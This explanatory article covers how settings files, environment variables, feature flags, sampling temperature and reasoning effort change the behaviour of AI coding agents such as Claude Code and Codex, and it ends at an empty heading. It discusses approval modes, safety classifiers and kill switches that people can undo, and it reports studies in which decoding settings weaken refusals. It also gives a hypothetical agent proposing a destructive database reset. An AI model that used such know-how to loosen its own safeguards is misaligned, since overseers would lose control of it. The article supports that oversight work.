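# Runtime configuration, feature flags and model routing as ways to change how an AI agent behaves

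## What runtime configuration is and where an agent's settings live

Runtime configuration is the set of values that a program reads when it starts or while it runs, and that change its behaviour without changing its source code. For an AI agent, retraining the model is not configuration either, because it changes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Each named value in the configuration is called a setting. Examples are the model the agent uses and the list of commands it may run without asking anyone.

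Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop to fulfil a goal, using tools to interact with its environment. In each pass through the loop, software sends the model the conversation so far, which at first is only the task. The software then searches the model's reply for tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command. It runs those calls, sometimes after asking the user, and adds the results to the conversation. The loop repeats until a reply indicates that the task is complete.

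The software in that description is the harness, which supplies the model's instructions, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, writes that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and attributes agency to the model and harness together rather than to the model alone. Whether or not that is right, a model on its own only produces text. The harness determines what text the model receives, which tools are available and which requested actions are carried out, and it consults a setting for nearly all of these decisions.

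### When a value becomes fixed

The task a user types also changes what an agent does, usually more than any setting does, but it is input rather than configuration because a setting applies to future tasks.

Values differ in how late they can change. Some are fixed when developers build the program. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, includes default instructions for each model in the program (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*), so changing that default text requires a new release. Other values are fixed when the program starts. The usual example is an environment variable, a named text value that the operating system passes to a program at launch. A user can also choose a model for one session without changing the saved default. Still other values are sent with each request to the model. Codex resends the whole conversation, the tool list and the instructions every time, so each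 request can in principle carry different values from the last.

A single program can apply changes to some settings while it is running and read others only at startup. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including edits to permissions, to a running session, but it reads certain other keys only at session start.

### One request, step by step

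Bolin's account shows which settings Codex reads as it turns a typed request into a finished change. Suppose a developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README.

1. Codex looks up the address of the model's API in its configuration. Any server that implements the same interface will do.
2. It looks for base instructions. If the user's configuration file names an instructions file, Codex reads that; if not, it uses the bundled text.
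3. It assembles the list of tools: its own, such as the shell; those that the API provides, such as web search; and those from MCP servers in the user's configuration. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.)
4. It inserts a message that describes the sandbox, which is the boundary on file and network access, and the occasions on which to ask for permission. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.
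5. It adds any standing developer instructions from the configuration file, then user instructions that it gathers from several sources, with the more specific ones later.
6. It adds the working directory and the type of shell, and finally the developer's message.

The server then turns all this into the prompt. It decides the order of the first three items (system message, tools, instructions). It alone supplies the content of the system message, so a complete record of the developer's machine would not contain everything the model received.

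When the model replies with a shell command, the approval and sandbox settings determine whether and how the command runs. Another setting limits the conversation's length in tokens (the units of text a model processes). Once the conversation exceeds that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. This kind of compaction can lose instructions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear when Claude Code summarises it.

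### Where settings live and who can write to them

Claude Code reads four settings files, and an organisation can add settings from a web console. OpenAI's *Config basics* lists close equivalents for Codex, from command-line options down to built-in defaults. Settings can also live outside these files, in places that the person using the agent may never see.

| Place | Who can write to it | What it reaches |
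|---|---|---|
| User file, in the home directory | The user, partly through the agent's menus | Every project on that machine |
| Shared project file, in the repository | Anyone who can commit to the repository | Everyone who clones it |
| Project-local file, outside version control | The user, and the harness on the user's approval | One person's work in one project |
| Organisation's managed settings | Administrators | The machines or accounts the organisation covers |
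| Command line and environment variables | Whoever, or whatever script, starts the program | Usually one session |
| Hosting platform | Whoever administers the deployment | Every copy the platform starts |
| Feature-flag service | Anyone with edit rights in the service | The users or requests that the flag's rules select |
| Fields in an API request | The code that builds the request | One request |
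| Vendor's servers | The vendor's staff | All customers, or a chosen share |

The second column includes the harness because it can write settings too. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command and the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", it writes a new allow rule into the project-local file, where the rule remains after the task ends. In the VS Code extension, the user can save the rule to the shared project file instead, which applies it to everyone on the project.

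Developers routinely clone repositories written by strangers, so both vendors restrict what a shared project file can do. Claude Code does not apply a shared file's allow rules until the user marks the folder as trusted, but it immediately applies rules that deny an action or require approval. Codex ignores all project configuration in untrusted projects. Even in trusted ones, it ignores project keys that would change the model provider, the server address or where telemetry is sent, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

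Where settings are stored also affects which ones are missing when an agent runs on another machine. A Claude Code session in the cloud starts from a fresh clone of the repository, so it lacks the user file and project-local file stored on the developer's laptop. An organisation's rules can also be missing. Codex fetches cloud-managed requirements on what OpenAI's *Managed configuration* calls a "best-effort basis", and continues without them if the download fails and it has no valid stored copy. The section on environment variables and feature flags covers how values from different places override one another.

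Outsiders can see only some of these settings in public repositories. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) collects 18,167 configuration files, which cover matters such as which files agents may modify and which actions need human approval. But Robbes and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the projects with agent guidance or configuration files keep all of them out of version control, and settings stored in user files, consoles or vendor servers never appear in a repository search.

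### The same agent under two sets of settings

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code breaks the task "fix the failing tests" into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before file edits and shell commands, so the developer sees at least three prompts, two for the test runs and one for the edit. In Auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky. If it blocks nothing, the developer sees no prompts. A developer can also stay in Manual mode and add a rule that allows the test command, which would reduce the three prompts to one.

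Both configurations may well produce the same patch on an uneventful run. The results can differ when the model proposes something unexpected, such as a command that resets a shared database before the tests. In Manual mode a person reads the command first and can refuse it, while in Auto mode the outcome depends on the classifier. The damage from such a command is hard to repair, because Claude Code can restore files from snapshots but cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases.

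In Codex, changing the approval mode changes the model's input as well as the harness's checks, because the permissions message from step 4 above is part of the prompt. The model may therefore propose different commands. Bolin does not measure how large that effect is.

Users can also save a group of settings under a name. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives the example of a "deep review" profile that sets the model, the reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers) and the approval policy, so users can switch all three with one option at launch.

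### Hard cases

A company might keep its agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, in a database so that product staff can edit it. The prompt is then configuration, because the harness reads it at run time and editing it doesn't change the code or weights. If the same prompt were compiled into the program, it would be code. Codex's base instructions are code unless the user's configuration file points to a replacement, in which case they are configuration.

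An instruction file in a repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, counts as configuration because its text applies in every session without anyone typing it. The classification is less obvious than for other settings because the file also resembles source code and user input. It sits in version control beside the code, but the harness adds its text to the prompt instead of executing it, and Codex sends its user instructions in the same role as the user's own messages. It is a weak form of configuration because the model may not follow it, whereas a permission rule would block the action. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which automatically generated instruction files did not improve agents' task success and human-written ones improved it only marginally. But success rates don't capture every change in behavior. Robbes and colleagues found files that contain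 an instruction for the agent never to sign its commits, which could change its conduct considerably without affecting a benchmark score.

A default value written in source code counts as code under the definition. A setting left blank takes the default, so an update that changes the default can change the agent's behavior even if the user has edited nothing. In version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, Auto became the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. Before that, it was the built-in starting mode only on certain subscription plans. A developer on another plan with an empty settings file could go from approving each command to approving almost none by installing the update. Anyone who wants to know how an agent is configured has to record the values in force, including defaults, not just what the settings files contain.

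The last case is a classifier threshold, the score above which a safety classifier flags a request. The threshold is runtime configuration belonging to the vendor if the vendor's staff can change it on a running system, and code if it is a constant in the program. Customers usually cannot tell which. They can use a key in Anthropic's *Settings reference* to set whether Claude Code switches to a fallback model after a flag or pauses to let the user choose, but the key does not affect what triggers the flag.

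### Code, configuration and reference settings

In each of these cases, the classification depends on how someone would change the value, even though the effect on the agent can be the same. Altering Codex's bundled instructions requires changing a public repository and shipping a release, while a laptop's owner can replace them on that machine by saving a file. When an administrator saves new cloud-managed requirements for Codex, they apply immediately to every matching user. OpenAI advises administrators to keep managed settings under change control, but the program cannot check whether they do.

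A setting with a fixed set of options only selects among behaviours that reviewed code already contains. No approval policy, for example, will give Codex a new capability. Such settings differ from code in what they can do, as well as in the process for changing them. But a setting can introduce new behaviour when its value is prose for the model to follow or a command for the harness to run. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) counts agent configuration as part of the software supply chain because an entry in a settings file can download and start a program.

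Such an entry is a reference setting, one whose value names something else. A plain setting contains its full value, so an approval policy of "on-request" keeps the same meaning as long as the program doesn't change. What a reference setting names can change while the line in the file stays the same. For example, Claude Code accepts "opus" as a model name and resolves it to its current default version of that family, so the same word can select different models in different months. Codex lets administrators require hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points such as before each command, but it enforces only the entries that name the scripts. The scripts reach each machine separately, so someone could replace one without changing the requirement.

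Kapner and colleagues counted one kind of reference setting in 2,660 public agent set-ups on GitHub. In 260 of them (9.8%), an MCP entry named a tool package without a version, so a later installation could fetch different code from the same entry. Among the 1,063 set-ups with any MCP configuration, the share was 24.5%. Their search favoured repositories that advertise agent tooling, so these figures are poor estimates for agents in general. They also examined declared settings rather than running systems, where a cached copy may delay the change in code. They recommend naming an exact version. Even then, the package can pull in other packages whose versions can change, unless a lockfile (a list of exact versions for every dependency) fixes those as well.

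## Environment variables and feature flags

A program gets its own copy of a list of environment variables from the program that starts it. It looks up the names its code mentions and normally passes the list on to any program it starts. If a developer types `export ANTHROPIC_MODEL=...` in a terminal and launches Claude Code from there, Claude Code finds that variable in its copy. On a server, the hosting platform builds the list from values an administrator entered in a console or a deployment script.

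The source repository contains the code that looks up a variable by name, but usually not its value. The value is stored in the terminal's memory, the hosting console, or a shell profile (a script in the user's home directory that runs whenever a terminal opens). Two developers with identical copies of a project can therefore run agents that behave differently, and the version history won't show why. However, Claude Code also reads variables from an `env` block in its settings files, including the shared project file, so a team can make a variable subject to review.

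A running program keeps the copy of its environment variables that it received at launch. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code picks up a changed shell variable only at the next launch. It applies most edits to an `env` block immediately, as it does with other settings, but a deleted entry stays in effect until the next launch. A developer who deletes a bad value without restarting could see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the variable was not the problem.

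Because the values are text, each program also has to interpret them. Most of Claude Code's on/off variables treat 0 as off. For a few, including `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, any non-empty value counts as on, so setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to 0 disables telemetry. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code could read a timeout of `1e6` as 1.

### Which value wins

When several settings files contain the same key, Claude Code uses the value from the source with the highest priority. Anthropic lists the sources from highest to lowest priority as managed settings, command-line arguments, the project-local file, the shared project file and the user file. But Claude Code merges permission rules across all the files.

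Environment variables do not have a single place in that order. Suppose a team sets its model in the shared project file, and a reviewed change updates that setting to a newer model. Months earlier, one developer had added a line to her shell profile to try a cheaper model and forgotten about it.

1. She opens a terminal. The profile runs and puts `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` into the environment.
2. She pulls the reviewed change, so her copy of the file now names the new model.
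3. She starts Claude Code, which checks `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` before the `model` key. It finds a value and ignores the key.
4. The agent runs on the cheaper model. The file is correct, and her copy of the repository matches everyone else's.

The team could prevent this by setting `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` itself in the file's `env` block, because Claude Code writes those entries over the values it inherited from the shell. (Anthropic lists a few variables that are exceptions to this.) So the same reviewed file loses to the shell under one key and beats it under another. Command-line options complicate things further:

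| Conflict | What Claude Code uses |
|---|---|
| `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` against the `model` key in a settings file | The variable |
| The same variable in the shell and in an `env` block | The `env` block |
| `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` against the `--model` option or `/model` command | The option or command |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` against `--effort` or `/effort` | The variable |

The last two rows follow opposite precedence rules. A typed `/model` command overrides its environment variable, but a typed `/effort` command does not, so a developer has to check the running session or look up the rule for each key to find out which value applies.

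### How a program evaluates a feature flag

With a feature flag, the deployed program contains both versions of a behaviour, and a condition in the code chooses between them. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, recommends keeping that condition separate from the logic that determines its result, so that developers can change the logic without editing the code that depends on it.

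Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026) describes a feature flag service that developers could use to try a new refund tool in a customer-support agent.

1. For each request, the program passes the flag library the flag's name, a default value and some facts about the request, such as the user's ID and plan.
2. The library reads the flag's rules from a cached copy nearby, which saves a slow call to a distant server.
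3. It goes through the targeting rules in priority order. One rule might give the new tool to all company staff.
4. If a matching rule applies to only a percentage of users, the library works out whether this user falls inside it. Users outside the percentage continue to the next rule.
5. If no rule applies, the library returns the default variation stored with the flag. If the evaluation itself fails, it returns the default value that the program supplied in step 1.

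The service and the code each have a default, and the two can differ. If a team finishes a rollout by changing only the default in the service, it may still get the old behaviour during an outage.

The percentage in step 4 depends on a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The request takes the new path if

hash(flag, user) mod 100 < rollout percentage.

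CraftQuest's *How Bucketing Works* describes a small flag plug-in that uses "mod 100", the remainder after division by 100, to give every user a bucket from 0 to 99. A 30% rollout covers buckets 0 to 29. Widening the rollout never takes the feature away from anyone who has it. For example, a user in bucket 17 stays on the old path at 10%, moves to the new one at 20%, and remains there at 50%.

The hash includes the flag's name so that a user's bucket for one flag is unrelated to their bucket for another. Otherwise, the same tenth of users would get every risky change first. LaunchDarkly's *percentage rollouts* describes a commercial version with 100,000 buckets and an additional "salt", a value specific to each flag. Changing the salt can move users to different variations even if the percentage stays the same.

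Whether the program hashes the user or each request matters a great deal for an agent. Suppose a task takes 20 requests and the rollout is at 10%. If the program hashes the user, about 10% of users get the new path for the whole task. If it hashes each request, the chance that a task avoids the new path entirely is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The other 88% of tasks switch between old and new behaviour partway through, which makes a comparison of the two hard to interpret. GitHub's *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* describes a per-call rollout like this, which GitHub reserves for internal changes such as faster database queries.

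Caching delays flag changes. Flagship spreads an edit across Cloudflare's network within seconds, but its browser library caches flags for a period the developer chooses. Until the caches refresh, two copies of an agent can follow different rules.

Claude Code can behave differently when it doesn't receive its feature flags. It fetches some flags from Anthropic, but skips the fetch if the user has turned off telemetry, and in most sessions that run through another provider such as Amazon Bedrock. On Pro, Max and Team plans, those sessions cannot start in Auto mode by default. A variable set for privacy reasons therefore changes how often the agent asks for approval. Even with fetching on, the first session after an installation can start in Manual mode and the second in Auto, because the flags arrive during the first.

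In that case the missing flag leaves the stricter behaviour in place, but only because the developers chose that default. Skipping the fetch also stops Claude Code from filtering out MCP tools whose input descriptions the API would reject, so a request that includes one of these tools fails.

### Release flags, experiments, permission flags and emergency switches

Hodgson sorts flags by how long they last and how often their value varies. Release flags hide unfinished code. They usually have the same value for everyone, and he expects most to last no more than a week or two. Experiment flags divide users into groups so that a team can compare two versions. They last for hours or weeks, until there is enough data. Permission flags give a feature to particular customers, such as those on a premium plan, and can last for years. They are unrelated to an agent's permission settings. Emergency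 switches let operators shut off part of a system when it fails or is overloaded, and a few stay in place indefinitely.

These differences affect who should be able to change a flag, and how quickly. Changing an experiment's flag partway through ruins the experiment, while an emergency switch has to be changeable without a new release. The same software often handles all four uses, and a single flag can move from one to another. Hodgson describes a product-recommendation panel that starts behind a release flag, becomes an experiment and ends up behind a switch for periods of heavy load. Control passes from developers to product staff and then to operators, so an approval process that worked for the release flag may not suit the switch.

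### Combinations and stale flags

Each on/off flag doubles the number of configurations a program can run in, so 12 independent flags give 2^12 = 4,096 configurations. GitHub runs its automated tests in two builds, one with every flag off and one with every flag on. With 12 flags, those two builds would cover about 0.05% of the configurations.

Real traffic also reaches configurations far from those two extremes. If each of the 12 flags is on for 50% of users, the hashing spreads users almost evenly over all 4,096 configurations. A service with 10,000 users would have two or three in each. A fault that needs one exact combination would affect so few people that their complaints would look like noise.

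Hodgson replies that most flags don't interact, so teams don't need to test every combination. He advises testing the configuration about to go live and the one to fall back on. That seems right for most software, but it is less reassuring for an agent, because flags that change the instructions, the tool list and the model all feed into the same prompt and could interact without sharing any code.

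If interactions between two flags are the main concern, far fewer runs are needed than for testing every combination. GitHub's two builds test every pair with both flags on and with both off, but never with one on and the other off. Seven test runs can cover all four cases for every pair among 12 flags. One run has every flag off, and each flag is on in a different set of four of the other six runs. There are 15 such sets, enough for all 12 flags. These tests can still miss faults that need three or more flags, and each run would need repeating because an agent's output varies.

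Teams can also keep the number of flags down by removing old ones. In *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, Tërnava (2026) measured how well two large open-source projects do this. She traced every flag in the main definition files of Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, and GitLab, a software development platform. Both projects intend their flags to be temporary. In August 2025, Kubernetes had 155 active flags and GitLab had 403.

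| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Median life | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any the project ever removed | 8 | 25 |

The median flag lasts about six releases in both projects, so much of the difference in lifespan comes from how often they release. The totals for Kubernetes overstate real activity because when developers re-sorted the file, the flags they moved were counted as added and removed, including more than a hundred of each on one day in 2022. The counts of active flags are more reliable. They grew over the whole period in both projects, although GitLab's had begun to level off. One Kubernetes flag has been in alpha, the earliest stage, since 2019.

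Code behind an old feature flag stays on the servers, and the flag can still turn it on, until someone deletes the code. GitHub wrote a script to delete the dead code branches that remain after a rollout, but someone has to run it.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong there. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

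Knight's order router took in large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. It contained a function named Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on August 1. The developers planned to delete Power Peg and reused its old flag to switch on the new feature. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

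On the morning of August 1, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers ran the new code, but on the eighth the same value started Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it sent child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and lost over $460 million.

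From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and no one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly but left the configuration unchanged, so orders kept arriving with the flag on and Power Peg started on those servers too. An agent's operators could make the same mistake by restoring last week's harness while keeping this week's flag settings.

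Hodgson cites Knight as a warning about badly managed flags "amongst other things", a fair qualification because the SEC put more weight on Knight's failure to check the installation and its lack of controls over what the router sent out. Still, if Knight had given the new feature a new flag, the eighth server would probably have had no code that responded to it. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

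### Should a safety switch be a flag?

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, so it kept trading while staff looked for the cause. People who run agents want a way to stop them and must decide whether to implement it as a flag or as a fixed rule in the code.

The main argument for flags is speed. GitHub can disable a flag in seconds, while undoing a deployment may take minutes. If an agent acts every five seconds, a ten-minute redeployment allows 120 more actions and a ten-second flag change allows two. Flags can also switch off one misbehaving capability while the rest of the agent keeps running, as AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* advises. They can help with unforeseen failures too. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post by a reliability engineer, argues that systems will always eventually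 behave in unexpected ways, and that operators are better off with more controls they can adjust at run time. These benefits depend on the harness checking the flag before each action. If it checks only when a task begins, a task already running will continue to its end despite the flag change.

The argument for code is that if anyone can flip a switch to stop an agent, anyone can usually undo it. At GitHub, most engineers can change flags through a web page. Cloudflare advertises that anyone on a team can change a flag without touching code, and it expects agents to turn on flags for their own new features. Both companies keep a history of changes, but a change is recorded only after it takes effect, whereas a code reviewer sees it beforehand. Kubernetes allows a stricter approach, in which its developers lock a flag to its default in the source code so that operators cannot change it.

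Some sessions may also never receive a flag. If Anthropic relied only on a fetched flag to stop some behaviour in Claude Code, the change would not apply to sessions that skip the fetch.

Switches can be faulty too, since people rarely use them. In December 2025, Cloudflare was deploying a fix for a security hole when the fix caused errors in an internal testing tool. The team turned the tool off with a global emergency switch, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* recounts. Cloudflare had used the switch before, but never on that kind of rule. The program skipped the rule correctly, then crashed when later code looked for the rule's result. Traffic failed for about 25 minutes for 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage shows that a flag can be unsafe even if all it does is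 turn something off, which is a good reason to test switches. AWS recommends testing whatever an agent falls back on when a capability is off.

A flag helps when people would otherwise stop the agent too late, and code helps when someone might remove a limit that should have stayed. A harness can use both by allowing an action only when the code and the flag both permit it. An operator can then suspend refunds in seconds even if the code allows them, but no flag can enable deleting a production database if the code forbids it. The team can then let many people turn a capability off but require a second person's approval to turn it back on.

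It is hard to choose whether an agent should keep issuing refunds when the flag service is unreachable. If refunds stop, customers can't get them during an outage at the flag vendor, but if they continue, operators can't use the flag to turn them off until the outage ends. For actions that nobody can undo, stopping is probably the better default, even though it will occasionally halt them needlessly.

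## Sampling parameters and reasoning effort

Sampling parameters affect how a server picks each token of the model's output, whereas a feature flag chooses between versions of a program's code. For each token of output, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The server converts these scores to probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. Tool calls are text too, so this draw can determine whether an agent runs a command or asks a question first.

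### How temperature changes the odds

Temperature, written T, controls how much the differences between scores matter. The softmax function gives token i, with score z_i, the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The first begins a request for the user's approval, the second begins a command that reads a file, and the third begins an unwanted command that deletes one. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the deletion has a probability of 1/11.11, or 9.0%.

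| Token begins | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for approval | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Reading a file | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| Deleting a file | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 14.8% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the deletion about nine times as likely. It never becomes the most likely option, because temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities but not their order. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting servers always choose the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

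Lowering the temperature makes the model's top choice more likely, even if that choice is harmful. If the deletion had the top score of 2, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would raise its probability from 66.5% to 86.7%, and greedy decoding would choose it every time.

Two other parameters remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The server then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

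In the example, top-k = 2 rules out the deletion at any temperature. The effect of top-p = 0.9 depends on the temperature, if the server applies the temperature first. At T = 1 the first two tokens add up to 91.0%, so the server drops the third, the deletion. At T = 1.1 they add up to only 89.6%, so the deletion stays in, with a probability of 10.4%. Both parameters filter tokens by probability, regardless of harm, so they would remove the request for approval instead if that were the unlikely token.

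### A small chance over a long run

An agent makes many such choices in one task. If each step has a chance p of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that at each step the model chooses between an ordinary action and an unwanted one whose first token scores 7 points lower. At a temperature of 1, the model has about a 0.09% chance of taking the unwanted action at each step, and a 17% chance of taking it at least once in 200 steps. At a temperature of 1.5, those chances rise to 0.93% and 85%. At 0.5, the chance over 200 steps is about 0.02%.

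This calculation assumes that the unwanted action is equally likely at every step and that the steps are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold for an agent, because all the steps in a run share one conversation and one task. Suppose 1% of tasks contain a misleading error message that gives the action a 9% chance at each step, and the other tasks carry no risk. The average chance per step is again 0.09%, but only about 1% of runs would contain the action. Reliably estimating the risk for whole runs therefore requires knowing how the risk is spread over tasks, as well as the average risk per step.

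### Experiments on temperature and refusal

Researchers have mostly studied these effects through refusals, because they are easy to count. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Huang and colleagues, which found that changing only the decoding settings could disrupt the safety training of open models.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. Each model answered 876 requests from two public benchmarks five times at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of requests whose five answers did not all receive the same label.

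| Flip rate at | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| T = 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The mean flip rate rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. But a flip can go in either direction, and full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen warns that this may reflect less coherent answers rather than safer behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that refusals became less consistent up to T = 1, but not that the models helped with more harmful requests.

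Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, so the flips at T = 0 are unexpected. Llama gave five identical answers for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is small rounding differences on the graphics processors. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 came from the judge, Claude, giving different labels to identical text. Larsen had left the judge's temperature at the API's default of 1.

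Most of the instability was in requests where the right answer is debatable. In a closer look at Llama with a different judge, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 89% of the copyright requests. None of the 15 self-harm requests were that unstable. In the same analysis, a single answer matched the majority of five for 98.7% of requests at T = 0 but only 90.3% at T = 1. A team that tests an agent at T = 0 and deploys it at T = 1 will therefore probably overestimate how consistently it refuses.

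Howard and colleagues tested how higher temperatures affect refusals in seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks, about half of which a model ought to refuse, and recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then drew ten answers to every prompt at each higher temperature. At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals remained refusals. The lowest result was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one benchmark, and the highest was 97.9%, for Gemma 4 12B on another.

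These results don't contradict Larsen's. Howard and colleagues used a higher temperature. They also started from prompts that a model had refused, so they could detect lost refusals but not new ones.

Their data can also be used to check the independence assumption. If 8.1% of answers lose the refusal and the ten answers are independent, 1 − 0.919^10, or 57%, of refused prompts should produce at least one non-refusal. The actual share ranged from 14.5% to 38.2%, depending on the model. Part of the gap comes from garbled answers, which count as lost refusals in the 8.1% but not in the actual share. The rest suggests that lapses cluster on particular prompts, such as the one about the misleading error message.

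Refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens, which helps explain why temperature affects them. With greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 refused 91 prompts from one harmful set and began 87 of those refusals with the same four words. At T = 2, 43% of its answers to these prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those answers still refused in different words.

Howard and colleagues used this regularity to build a fix. Their server first generates a few tokens greedily. If these match a known refusal opening, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples an answer at the chosen temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals at T = 2 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. A vendor that controls the server can therefore let customers raise the temperature without losing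 many refusals, although the method doesn't block harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

### Do these results apply to current frontier models?

The softmax formula is the same for a model of any size, so I would not expect the direction of the effect to reverse in larger models, but its magnitude could be very different. A model that gives a refusal nearly all the probability at T = 1 will rarely fail to refuse at that temperature. A larger model won't necessarily be this consistent, since the lowest figure in Howard and colleagues' study came from their largest model. Both experiments also used single prompts, while an agent works through a long conversation with tools, where a lapse can be an action as well as a sentence.

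Many frontier APIs no longer accept these parameters. In August 2025, Anthropic barred customers from setting temperature and top-p together on Claude Opus 4.1, according to its *Release Notes*. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, according to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many vendors' models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted an error showing that the model rejected a temperature of 0.1 and supported only the default of 1. OpenAI later allowed other temperatures on some GPT-5 versions, but only with reasoning switched off.

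Services handle unsupported values differently. OpenAI's server rejected the request described in the forum thread, so the developer found out at once. For Opus 4.7, OpenRouter ignores the value and processes the request anyway. An operator who sets the temperature to 0 to make an agent more predictable therefore gets no warning that the setting has no effect.

Temperature therefore matters most to people who run open models on their own servers or use older models through an API. They may not have chosen the value they are using, because a harness can set its own. Terminus-2, a harness for command-line tasks, defaults to 0.7.

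### What reasoning effort controls

On many newer models, the main setting left to the customer is reasoning effort. OpenAI offers it as a list of named values that starts with "none", "minimal" and "low". Unlike temperature, it has no formula behind it that applies to every model. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, describe several ways in which developers implement it:

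- OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to respond to effort keywords in the system prompt.
- Qwen3 has a thinking budget, and the server interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out.
- Kimi K3's developers penalised it during training for exceeding a token budget, which also covered the text of its tool calls.

So "high" effort on one model may not resemble "high" on another. The harness also affects how much a given model reasons. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports running Kimi K3 on the same tasks at the same effort in several harnesses. The model produced more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another.

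The available controls also change between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a fixed budget of thinking tokens, but according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the newer model rejects such a request and supports only adaptive thinking, in which the amount of reasoning varies with the task. OpenRouter ignored its general effort setting on Claude models until June 22, 2026, when it began passing the setting on for Claude 4.6 and later. A program that had sent "low" for months without effect could have become cheaper and less thorough that day, even though its owner hadn't edited it. Vendors can also change the default, as Anthropic did in Claude Code.

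### Does more effort solve more tasks?

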